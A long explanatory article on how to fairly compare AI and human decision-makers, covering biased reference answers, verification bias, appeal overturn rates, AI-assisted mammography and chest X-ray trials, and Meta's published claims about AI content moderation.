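| The machine repeats two-thirds of the reference errors | 74.5% | 85% |
| People repeat two-thirds of the reference errors | 90% | 71% |

In the second row, the machine seems to lead by 10.5 points although it is five points worse. This could happen if engineers trained it on past decisions by the people who now set the reference answers. If those people wrongly treat a joke between friends as harassment, the machine will learn to do the same, and the audit will count its mistake as correct. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) acknowledges this kind of weakness in its own test, where the training and test labels came from the same source.

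The bias in the third row favours people. It could arise if the auditors trained the reviewers, or if both rely on the same mistaken guidance. A larger sample would not reduce this bias. The organisation needs some reference answers from people who did not help train the reviewers or the machine.

### Panels, adjudication and ranges

The usual remedy for unreliable reference answers is to ask several experts, who answer separately and don't see what the reviewer or the machine decided. If each expert is wrong 15% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote of three is wrong about 6% of the time, and a majority vote of five about 2.7%. A reviewer who is really 85% accurate would score 74.5% against a single expert, 80.7% against the panel of three and 83.1% against the panel of five. Real panels are less accurate than this because experts tend to be wrong about the same cases.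 The 15 experts who predicted A/B tests, for example, were worth fewer than two independent experts.

Adjudication needs fewer opinions than a majority of three, because the third expert decides only the cases on which the first two disagree. For yes-or-no questions, it gives the same answers if the third expert works independently. In the example, the first two would disagree on 25.5% of cases, so the organisation would need about 2.26 opinions per case instead of three. A senior adjudicator who hears both arguments may do better than an ordinary third vote. But Elangovan and colleagues point out that the adjudicator's answer is still one more opinion, and a different adjudicator might have chosen the other side. If the file records only the final answer, a reader cannot tell a 2–1 decision from a unanimous one.

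If the experts are also being tested, each can be scored against the others. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) uses this leave-one-out design to compare AI models with individual dermatologists. The design requires three separate diagnoses for every case. Of 318 cases that all three dermatologists considered good enough to judge, only 78 met the study's conditions. The dermatologists were less confident about these 78 than about the 240 excluded cases, so even a careful method for handling disagreement can change the mix of cases.

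More experts can't settle a case if the evidence is insufficient. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*. Annotation uncertainty comes from having too few experts or unreliable ones, and further opinions reduce it. Inherent uncertainty remains however many experts look, for instance because a photograph doesn't show enough to tell two skin conditions apart. Adjudication can produce a single answer in such a case without removing the uncertainty.

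Stutz and colleagues therefore score classifiers against a distribution of possible answers. Their data contain photographs of skin problems, each with ranked lists of possible diagnoses from several dermatologists. A statistical model turns these lists into many plausible sets of probabilities for 419 conditions. The researchers score each classifier against every set and average the results.

In one case, six dermatologists were divided mainly between haemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Two statistical models produced sets of likelihoods for the possible conditions, and two classifiers each named three conditions. The first classifier's list included both diagnoses, and it contained the most likely condition in practically every set. The second classifier's list left out melanoma, and it contained the most likely condition in 70% of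 one model's sets and 52% of the other's. Scoring against a single answer would have marked the second classifier either right or wrong.

At least a quarter of the cases were significantly uncertain, and a classifier's accuracy could vary by up to 4% between the most and least favourable sets. The usual single-answer scores were typically too high. However, the results depend on how reliable the dermatologists are assumed to be in the statistical model. No setting is obviously correct, so Stutz and colleagues tried a range.

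A moderation team could use a much simpler version. If three of five experts would remove a post, a decision to remove it earns 0.6 of a point and a decision to keep it earns 0.4. This scoring allows for uncertainty about the right answer, but it's a poor measure of skill on evenly divided cases, where every decision earns about half a point.

Reporting a range is simpler still. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, a second language model from a different family relabelled the 1,065 test items and disagreed with the original labels on 37. Measured against the original labels, Laya, the model under test, was 86.9% accurate, with errors on about 40% of the disputed items and 12% of the rest. Its accuracy is 88.0% if an answer can match either label and about 85% if it must match both. This three-point range is narrow enough to be useful, although it doesn't account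 for mistakes the two language models may share. On a queue where experts dispute a fifth of the cases, the range could be close to 20 points.

### When nobody checks most of the answers

Even perfect reference answers can mislead if auditors obtain them only for selected cases. Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when a test result influences whether a patient gets the more reliable examination that would show if the test was right. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals, 54% of which had this bias.

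*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) demonstrates a correction that the statisticians Begg and Greenes published in 1983. The paper applies it to data from 2,688 patients who had a heart scan. Doctors checked only 471 of them with coronary angiography, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries.

| | Diseased | Healthy | Not checked | Total |
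|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scan | 195 | 232 | 996 | 1,423 |
| Negative scan | 5 | 39 | 1,221 | 1,265 |

Among the patients whom doctors checked, the scan detected the disease in 195 of the 200 who had it (97.5% sensitivity) but cleared only 39 of the 271 who didn't (14.4% specificity). However, doctors had checked 30% of patients with positive scans and only 3.5% of those with negative scans, so the calculation rarely included patients whose disease the scan had missed.

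The correction applies the disease rate among checked patients to everyone with the same scan result. About 45.7% of checked patients with positive scans had the disease, so an estimated 650 of all 1,423 patients with positive scans had it. The rate among checked patients with negative scans was 11.4%, which gives an estimated 144 of 1,265. The scan therefore found about 650 of 794 diseased patients, and its sensitivity falls to 81.9%. Its specificity rises to 59.2% by the same method.

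The correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, the decision to check was unrelated to whether they had the disease. de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, explain that nobody can test this assumption with the data at hand. The assumption would be false if doctors also sent patients for angiography because of symptoms that nobody recorded. Arifin and Yusof also try a method that allows the decision to depend on the disease itself, which gives a sensitivity of 71.2%. The estimates rely on only five diseased patients with negative scans, and *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* warns that such corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives.

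A more cautious approach is to calculate accuracy under the best and worst possible results for the unchecked cases. *Diagnostic Performance of 99mTc-MAG3 Renal Scintigraphy for Acute Tubular Necrosis* does this for scans of 42 kidney transplants, 25 of which doctors had biopsied. The corrected sensitivity was 94.9%, with limits of 77.8% and 96.6%. For the heart scans, where doctors left more than 80% of patients unchecked, the same calculation gives limits of about 14% and 99.6%, which are too wide to be useful.

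A moderation team that checks most removals but few of the posts it left up would likewise overestimate its sensitivity and underestimate its specificity. If the machine's score also affects which posts auditors check, the correction has to group posts by both the reviewer's decision and the score. Auditing a random sample from each group ensures that the correction's assumption holds.

A related bias can arise when every case is checked, but by different methods. de Groot and colleagues describe a study of a simple test for elbow fractures. The plan was to X-ray patients who tested positive and telephone those who tested negative a week or so later. A phone call can miss a fracture that an X-ray would show. Contrary to the plan, 181 patients with negative results also had an X-ray. de Groot and colleagues assumed that these patients were in effect a random selection of those who tested negative,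 and estimated what X-rays would have shown for everyone. On that estimate, the share of negative results that were right fell below the desired 97%. A platform would have the same problem if a panel checked its removals and one hurried auditor checked everything else.

### Why appeal overturn rates are not error rates

Appeals are a form of selective checking in which users choose most of the cases. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that reviews disputes about platforms' decisions under the Digital Services Act. According to its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026*, it reviewed 1,433 cases in which platforms had left up content reported as hate speech, and overturned the platform's decision in 1,006 (70%).

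This does not mean that platforms get 70% of hate-speech decisions wrong, or even 70% of decisions to leave reported posts up. The 1,006 overturned decisions could come from a platform that left up 100,000 reported posts and was wrong about 5,000 of them, or from one that was wrong about 50,000.

People who submit disputes have reasons to pick clear violations. Three civil society groups that campaign against hate speech or promote better reporting submitted more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about content that platforms had left up, and Appeals Centre Europe sided with them in 68%. Another organisation submitted hundreds of racist posts from around a single football match and won all 20 of the cases reviewed so far. The overturn rate for hate speech was 83% for TikTok and 58% for YouTube, but the two platforms can't be fairly ranked on these rates because different people may have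 submitted different kinds of post.

The overturn rate also depends on which decisions are included. Across all types of dispute, Appeals Centre Europe overturned 59% of the decisions it could review. In another 7,378 cases, mostly account suspensions, it did not receive the content and decided for the user by default. Including those cases would raise the rate to 88% but add no evidence that the platforms had been wrong.

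A ruling that overturns a decision is also an expert opinion on what may be a close case. Appeals Centre Europe applies the platforms' own policies, but its decisions aren't binding, and platforms have rejected or ignored most of those it made for the three groups. The platforms may be reluctant to admit mistakes, or they may disagree with it about what the policies mean.

Platforms' internal appeals have similar limits. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed, but this rate doesn't cover decisions that nobody appealed.

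### What successful appeals can prove

Appeals can't provide an estimate of the error rate, but they can set a minimum. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), all at Meta, imagine a platform that removes a million posts and later reverses 47,000 of the removals on appeal. Its error budget is 3%, which allows 30,000 wrongful removals. If each reversal corrects a real mistake, at least 47,000 removals were wrong, so the platform has exceeded its budget.

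The true number of wrongful removals is at least 47,000 regardless of who chose to appeal, because wronged users who didn't appeal can only add to it. The platform has exceeded the limit as soon as the count passes 30,000, so it doesn't have to wait for every appeal.

Some reversals may not correct real mistakes, for instance if the platform restored a post as a gesture of goodwill. If ε is the share of such reversals,

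wrongful removals ≥ (1 − ε) × reversals.

The conclusion holds as long as ε is below 1 − 30,000/47,000, or 36.2%. It also needs several other assumptions:

- Every reversal in the count concerns one of the million removals, and no removal counts twice. Counting all reversals in a given month would break this rule, because some would concern older removals.
- The second reviewer saw the same evidence as the first decision-maker and applied the same version of the policy equally strictly.
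- The platform fixed its target before it knew the results, and the target applies to this particular set of removals.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the limit on ε will usually be high enough for a platform to act without measuring ε. This seems optimistic for close cases. Suppose the 47,000 reversals came from 200,000 appeals, and the second reviewers were wrong 10% of the time, whether or not the original removal was correct. About 34,000 of the appealed removals would then have been wrong, and the reviewers would have reversed about 30,400 of them. The other 16,600 reversals would be mistakes, making ε about 35%, just under the limit. On a queue where reviewers are wrong 15% of the time, the argument would fail. Agarwal and colleagues do describe how to measure ε, by having someone recheck a sample of successful appeals without knowing the outcome.

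The method can show that a platform missed its target, but it can't show that the platform met it. A platform could lower its error count by rejecting more appeals. If the original decision-maker, the appeal reviewer and the auditor all misread a policy in the same way, the auditor will mark the wrong decisions as correct and most appeals against them will fail.

Agarwal and colleagues apply similar reasoning to violations that a platform missed. If the platform made a million removals and later confirmed 140,000 user reports about other posts it had wrongly left up, it caught at most 1,000,000 of 1,140,000 violations, so its recall is no higher than 87.7%. This limit holds only if the million includes every removal of violating content in the area under study, whichever team or program made it. The paper is purely theoretical and does not test the method on a platform's records.

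The paper is about automated removals, but the same arithmetic applies to human reviewers. On the hypothetical platform with 2,000 escalated posts, reviewers removed 840 posts, 140 of them wrongly. If 50 users appealed successfully and all 50 reversals were right, the platform would know that at least 6% of those removals were wrong, when the true figure is 16.7%. If the same method gave a minimum of 2% for the machine's removals, the platform could not conclude that the machine was more precise, because users may have been less likely to appeal against the machine.

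## What do screening programmes that divide reading between AI and radiologists show?

Breast screening programmes can judge a division of work between AI and radiologists by comparing all the women screened under one arrangement with all the women screened under another. This whole-workflow comparison includes every woman, whether a radiologist, a machine or both examined her mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and does not require scoring the AI or the radiologists on their own share of the scans.

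### What programmes count

In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. Screening staff call this a recall, which has nothing to do with "recall" as another name for sensitivity. Programmes mainly count four things:

- The detection rate is the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened.
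- The recall rate is the number of women called back per 1,000. Most of them turn out not to have cancer, and the share who do is the precision of recall.
- The biopsy rate is the number of women per 1,000 from whom doctors take a tissue sample.
- Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due. Readers missed some of them, and others were not yet visible.

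A programme could raise its detection rate by recalling far more women, or by finding growths that would never have caused harm. Interval cancers are the closest thing to a count of missed cancers, but they take about two years to appear.

A radiologist's recall rate and precision also change when a machine removes normal scans. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) provides the counts needed to calculate by how much. The study, PRAIM, includes 201,079 women whose scans radiologists read without AI support. An AI program scored these scans anyway and tagged 107,164 as normal. The second column excludes the tagged scans and keeps every decision on the others unchanged.

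| | All scans | Without the scans tagged normal |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scans | 201,079 | 93,915 |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 38.4 | 69.9 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.0 | 12.5 |
| Precision of recall | 15.6% | 17.9% |
| Specificity (counting women with no detected cancer as healthy) | 96.7% | 94.2% |

The recall rate almost doubles, although the radiologists made the same decisions. A manager who compared it with last year's rate would think they had become much too cautious. The spectrum effect also makes their specificity look worse. It makes their precision look better, because only 2% of the recalls among the tagged scans led to a cancer diagnosis.

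### How PRAIM compared the two workflows

PRAIM covered 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The AI program came from the company Vara, some of whose staff helped write the study. It tagged the least suspicious scans as normal in the radiologist's worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these scans to be normal, the program marked the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider.

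Each radiologist chose, scan by scan, whether to use Vara's software or their usual software, and these choices determined each woman's group. A woman belonged to the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists used Vara's software, and to the control group if neither did. Only one radiologist used it for 152,970 of the 260,739 women in the AI group.

Some radiologists read the scans tagged normal in Vara's software and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it let them zoom in on all four images of a woman's breasts at once. The AI group therefore had an easier case mix, with 59.4% of its scans tagged normal, compared with 53.3% in the control group.

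Eisemann and colleagues dropped their original analysis plan and corrected for this with overlap weighting. They estimated each scan's propensity score, the probability that radiologists would read it with AI, given who the radiologists were and whether the scan had a normal tag. If the probability is p, a scan in the AI group gets a weight of 1 − p and a scan in the control group gets a weight of p. For example, if a pair of radiologists used AI for 80 of 100 tagged scans, those 80 scans count 0.2 each and the other 20 count 0.8 each, so both groups contribute 16. Pairs who almost always or almost never used AI count for very little, because they have few scans in one group to compare with the other.

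The next table gives the weighted results. The last column comes from a simulation in which radiologists did not read the scans tagged normal.

| Per 1,000 women | Control group | AI group | AI group, tagged scans unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 5.7 | 6.7 (+17.6%) | 6.7 (+16.7%) |
| Recalls | 38.3 | 37.4 (−2.5%) | 32.6 (−15.0%) |
| Biopsies | 9.6 | 10.4 (+8.2%) | 10.1 (+5.8%) |

The 95% confidence interval for the increase in detection runs from 5.7% to 30.8% with AI support, and from 4.9% to 29.9% in the simulation. Chance could explain the small fall in recalls with AI support, but would be unlikely to produce the 15% fall in the simulation. Neither increase in biopsies is statistically significant.

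For the simulation, Eisemann and colleagues assumed that the 56.7% of scans tagged normal went straight to a final result of "normal". They excluded any recalls and cancer diagnoses from these scans in the AI group but kept all of those in the control group. Before weighting, this removed 20 of the AI group's 1,679 cancers and 1,905 of its 11,603 recalls. The radiologists had therefore recalled about 95 women from the tagged scans for every cancer they found there.

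The simulation uses decisions that radiologists made on the remaining scans while they were also reading the easy ones. If they read only the remaining scans, where cancer is more than twice as common, they might recall women more readily or tire sooner. They would also save less than 56.7% of their reading time. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a tagged scan and 67 seconds on any other, so the tagged scans took up about 46% of reading time in the AI group.

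### What the radiologists' choices leave open

Before weighting, the AI group had a higher recall rate than the control group (44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4), but after weighting its rate was lower. The AI group's larger share of normal scans can't explain the reversal, because its unweighted recall rate was higher among both tagged and untagged scans. The reversal therefore depends on adjusting for which radiologists read the scans. That adjustment is sensible, since some radiologists recall many more women than others, but it makes the finding on recalls rely heavily on the statistical model.

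The model also can't correct for unrecorded reasons for choosing the software. A radiologist might have noticed something odd on a scan and chosen accordingly. Eisemann and colleagues tested for remaining bias by replacing the AI with a made-up intervention that should have had no effect. They estimated its effect on detection at 0.8% and concluded that no bias remained, but the confidence interval of −9.9% to 11.6% also allows for a bias large enough to account for much of the 17.6% increase.

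The AI group had one more cancer detected per 1,000 women, and 0.6 of that increase was ductal carcinoma in situ, meaning abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. Detection of invasive cancer was 7.8% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. PRAIM's published results do not include interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, so they can't show whether the AI group had fewer missed cancers or just more diagnoses.

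Eisemann and colleagues also write that 204 cancers diagnosed after a safety-net warning would otherwise have been missed. That number is probably too high, because the warning went to one radiologist and the other might already have marked the same scan as suspicious. The scan would then have gone to a consensus conference without the warning.

### The randomised trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI, so radiologists did not choose which scans were read with AI. In the AI group, a program gave each scan a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The program also helped radiologists look for suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

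*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, and that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the control group were recalled, and 1.5% of each group were recalled unnecessarily, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

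*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results, including the interval cancers that PRAIM lacks. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, which is 12% fewer, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept the AI workflow as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, and they narrowly did. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the count, but chance could easily explain the difference.

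Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, a statistically significant difference. Specificity was 98.5% in both. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers, which for the AI group is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Most of the improvement comes from the additional cancers found at screening. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%.

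The two kinds of cancer together come to about 8.0 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.8 in the control group. Because the trial assigned women at random, the true rate of cancer should have been about the same in both groups, so the extra 1.2 per 1,000 must mostly be cancers that would otherwise have been found at a later screening or never. Gommers and colleagues found higher sensitivity for invasive cancer but not for cancer in situ. This is some evidence that the AI group's extra diagnoses were not mainly of harmless growths, though results from later screening rounds would give a clearer answer.

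MASAI is the best evidence so far that a workflow with AI can match or improve on two radiologists while using much less of their time. It doesn't show which part of the workflow was responsible. It also didn't test PRAIM's simulation, because a radiologist still read every scan. A larger UK trial, EDITH, recently began recruiting and will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

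### Earlier simulations of referring uncertain scans

PRAIM grew out of a study that used old scans to simulate a review queue. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) had an earlier version of Vara's program classify scans as normal or suspicious when its confidence was high. For the rest, they used the decision a radiologist had originally made. Vara funded the work. The results below come from 82,851 scans at two sites whose data were not used to train the program, weighted to match a normal screening population.

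| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| AI on confident scans, radiologist on the rest | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI was worse than a radiologist overall, but the two combined were better than either alone. Leibig and colleagues compare the AI and radiologists on the confident scans, where the AI did better. They don't make this comparison in the main text for the scans referred to radiologists, but readers can make a rough one from the table. The AI working alone uses a single cut-off between the two thresholds that define a confident scan, so it makes the same decisions on confident scans as it does in the combined system. The entire difference between the second and third rows must therefore come from the referred scans.

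On the referred scans, radiologists found enough more cancers to raise overall sensitivity by 5.2 points, and cleared enough more healthy women to raise overall specificity by 3 points. About 35% of healthy women's scans were referred, so the radiologists' specificity on them was eight or nine points higher than the AI's. Escalation therefore clearly improved accuracy, even though these scans were probably harder than average for radiologists too.

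Screening had found all the cancers in this study, so a cancer that both original radiologists missed could not count against them or in favour of an AI that spotted it. German screening found only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The 87.2% for one radiologist would be nearer 61% if the cancers that screening did not find were included.

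*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; final version 2023) refined the method in a system called CoDoC. The system uses past cases to estimate, for each possible AI score, whether the AI or the clinician is more likely to be right. It refers a scan to the clinician only if the clinician is more likely to be right, even when the AI's confidence is low. It smooths these estimates across neighbouring scores so that a few unusual cases don't determine the rule.

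CoDoC was tested on scans from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. When it referred some scans to the usual two readers, it reached a sensitivity of 68.3% and a specificity of 96.9%, compared with 67.6% and 96.1% for those readers alone and 64.9% and 93.9% for the AI alone. Readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. These main results cover the whole test set, so they don't show how accurate clinicians and the AI were on the referred scans.

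A second test, on chest X-rays from people screened for tuberculosis in Bangladesh, comes closer to that comparison. CoDoC improved on three of five commercial AI programs but not on the other two, which were already much more accurate than the radiologists. To give the referral rule its best chance, Dvijotham and colleagues then let it choose up to ten separate ranges of scores and fitted it directly to the test data, which would normally be invalid because it inflates the results. Even so, it hardly improved on those two programs. Handing X-rays to radiologists would not have helped much in any range of scores, so a queue selected by AI confidence would have taken up their time with almost no gain in accuracy. Radiologists might still have helped with X-rays selected in some other way.

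Some simulations assume how well radiologists do on the remaining scans instead of measuring it. In *Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader*, Seker, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2024) studied 105 women with breast cancer in a Turkish programme. They simulated a workflow in which AI clears the least suspicious scans and one radiologist reads the rest, and reported that it would find 100 of the cancers, compared with the 68 that the programme's radiologists had found. But 100 is the number of cancers that the AI did not clear, so the result assumes that the radiologist would find every one of them. The programme's radiologists had found only 67 of those 100, even with two people reading each scan.

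### Chest X-rays and the missing normal scans

Hospitals take far more chest X-rays than mammograms, and several companies and research groups have tested programs that could report the normal ones without a radiologist. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* and found that the share of X-rays the AI removed ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%. Much of this variation comes from differences in who was sampled. The next table uses the review's counts for four of the studies.

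| Who had the X-rays | Abnormal before sorting | Removed by AI | Abnormal X-rays wrongly removed | Abnormal among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK hospital and GP patients | 85% | 15% | 0.4% | 99.7% |
| People at health checks in South Korea | 11% | 43% | 2.8% | 19% |
| Visa applicants in the United Arab Emirates | 1.5% | 71% | 3.8% | 5% |
| General population in India | 0.3% | 99.8% | 33% | 99.8% |

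The UK program recognised 98% of normal X-rays, but could remove only 15% of the total because few were normal. The Indian program removed almost everything, including a third of the abnormal X-rays. A hospital therefore can't use a program's results on one population to predict how much work the program would save on another.

The review's range is slightly wrong. The 28.0% figure for a Danish study is the share of normal X-rays that the AI removed. The AI removed 8.5% of all X-rays, which is lower than the reported minimum.

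Vasilev and colleagues conclude, on thin evidence, that these programs are ready for clinical use. Only one large study took place in real clinical conditions, and Vasilev led it. According to the review, the AI in that study raised no false alarms on 315,201 normal X-rays, and 45% of people having routine checks had something abnormal. Elsewhere, the review puts the usual share at 1% to 20%. One possible explanation is that the study counted every X-ray the AI passed on to radiologists as abnormal, which would make its perfect specificity meaningless.

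The last column of the table shows how this would affect the measurement of radiologists' accuracy. In the UK sample, radiologists would be left with 3,304 X-rays to read, of which only ten would be normal. A radiologist who called every X-ray abnormal would be 99.7% accurate, and ten normal X-rays would be too few to estimate a careful radiologist's specificity.

Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, worry that radiologists could become less confident about calling an X-ray normal if they got less regular practice with normal ones. Nash and colleagues suggest keeping radiologists' lists mixed, or giving them a random selection of normal X-rays. As a separate check on the AI, they propose that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays it calls normal. UK law does not yet allow reporting without a human, so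 hospitals there could plan for the loss of practice before they remove normal X-rays from radiologists' lists.

Mixing a random selection of X-rays tagged normal into the radiologists' lists would also provide a random audit of the radiologists. PRAIM's control group gives an idea of the extra work. Suppose the programme had removed the 107,164 scans tagged normal but returned a random 5% of them to the lists. Radiologists would have had 5,358 scans to read on top of the remaining 93,915, or about 6% more. They would have recalled around 58 of the women in the sample, and counting each of these recalls 20 times would give an estimate of their recall rate on all scans, accurate to within about 1.5 per 1,000. The sample would not give a similarly accurate estimate of sensitivity, because radiologists found only 25 cancers among all the scans tagged normal, and 5% of those scans would probably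 include one or two of the cancers.

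## What do platforms' published comparisons of AI and human moderators establish?

Eisemann and colleagues published enough counts for outsiders to work out how radiologists' figures would change without the easy scans. Outsiders know much less about social media moderators. Since March 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has cited tests in which AI made fewer mistakes than its human moderators, and it has moved much of their work to AI. Meta has not published enough detail to show whether the tests were fair.

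### Meta's claims

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside companies that supply moderators. One of these is Accenture, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta said that in early tests the AI had caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

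*Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that large language models had replaced about half of all human review requests by June, and that Meta planned for AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of the year. Insiders said the main aim was to help pay for Meta's investments in AI. Meta denied this and cited internal tests in which language models made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta gave the Guardian the same two percentages in November and attributed them to its "latest tests".

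It is unclear whether the November figures came from a new test. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that the June figures came from tests since March. It also says Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and had recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The 13% could therefore apply to a model Meta was already replacing.

Both percentages are relative, so they don't show how often people or the AI were wrong. Suppose people remove 1,000 posts, 900 correctly and 100 wrongly. An AI that found 10% more violations would remove 990 posts correctly. If "13% fewer mistakes" means 13% fewer wrongful removals, it would remove 87 wrongly, and precision would rise from 90% to 91.9%. If it means that the share of removals that are wrong fell by 13%, from 10% to 8.7%, the AI would remove about 94 posts wrongly, which is only 6% fewer.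 Meta might also be counting missed violations as mistakes. Finding 10% more violations could mean catching 55% of them instead of 50%, or 88% instead of 80%.

Some of Meta's other results from March don't measure accuracy. One AI system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, but reviewers may never have seen those attempts. Software can check far more activity than people can, which is a good reason to use it even if people would judge each case just as well. The sexual solicitation result could partly reflect the same advantage if the AI searched more posts than the review teams did.

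### What employees say

Meta's employees describe a less successful change. According to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), they told the Guardian that AI struggles with nuance, especially outside English, and removes legitimate posts. Layoffs have left some moderation teams with half their former staff or fewer, and employees say users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected. Some staff told the Financial Times that Meta's performance measures were inadequate. Meta rejects this criticism, denies political bias and says users can appeal.

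Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. The increase is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't give an error rate, because the group can count only the takedowns it learns about and some of those may have been justified. More users may also have started reporting to it.

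The employees and Meta could both be right, because average accuracy can improve while some users get worse decisions. Suppose people are wrong on 10% of posts in every language, and 80% of the test posts are in English. If the AI is wrong on 7.5% of English posts and 13.5% of the others, its overall error rate is 8.7%. Overall, it makes 13% fewer mistakes than people do, but it makes 35% more on posts that aren't in English.

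Meta's precision figures are some evidence against a general rise in wrongful removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by mid-2026. The share of removals that were wrong therefore changed little on Facebook and fell by roughly a third on Instagram.

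AI may not have caused that fall. A company can raise its precision by removing only the clearest violations, whether people or AI make the decisions. Precision also doesn't count the violations that everyone missed. A worldwide average could hide the problems that employees report with particular languages.

### What is public about the tests

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) gives the most information about how the company tests its models. Before an AI system makes real decisions, Meta compares the system's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers". Meta deploys the system only if it consistently performs better than current methods.

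This procedure counts in Meta's favour. Comparing two sets of decisions makes most sense if both cover the same posts. If those posts were also a random sample of the work Meta wants to automate, the objection about case mix fails. Beating the most experienced reviewers would also be impressive, because they are probably more accurate than the average moderator.

However, the experienced reviewers' decisions may have been the reference answers against which Meta scores both the AI and its ordinary reviewers. That would be a sensible design, but the AI would then have beaten only the ordinary reviewers. Meta also trained its models partly on reviewers' past decisions on appeals, according to heise online. If the people who made those decisions also set the reference answers, any mistakes the AI shared with them would count in its favour. Meta has not said whether the 13% figure came from this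 scoring procedure.

Meta also hasn't said how many posts it used in the comparison or where they came from. Their source matters because Meta's reviewers no longer see an ordinary mix of posts. In *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta said it was using language models to remove posts from review queues when the models were highly confident that the posts broke no rules. It later said it would focus people on the most sensitive and difficult areas. If Meta compared reviewers' everyday decisions with the AI's, the reviewers probably judged harder posts than the AI did.

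The reviewers and the AI may also have had different information. In one of Meta's examples, an AI system prevented an account takeover by noticing a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. Meta says each of these would look harmless to a reviewer who saw it alone. A reviewer who saw all three together might have noticed the takeover too.

Small differences in error rates also depend on how people label the posts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a rise in the estimated prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed this apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflows, which affected how people labelled the samples. If different labelling can raise an estimate by about half, it could plausibly create or hide a 13% difference in mistakes.

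Meta has also begun using AI to help measure prevalence. If it used AI to score the moderation tests too, the model being tested and the model checking it could make the same mistakes. For precision, at least, Meta relied on human labels as of December 2025. Meta's *Precision* (2025) says two people may label the same post, with a third to settle disagreements.

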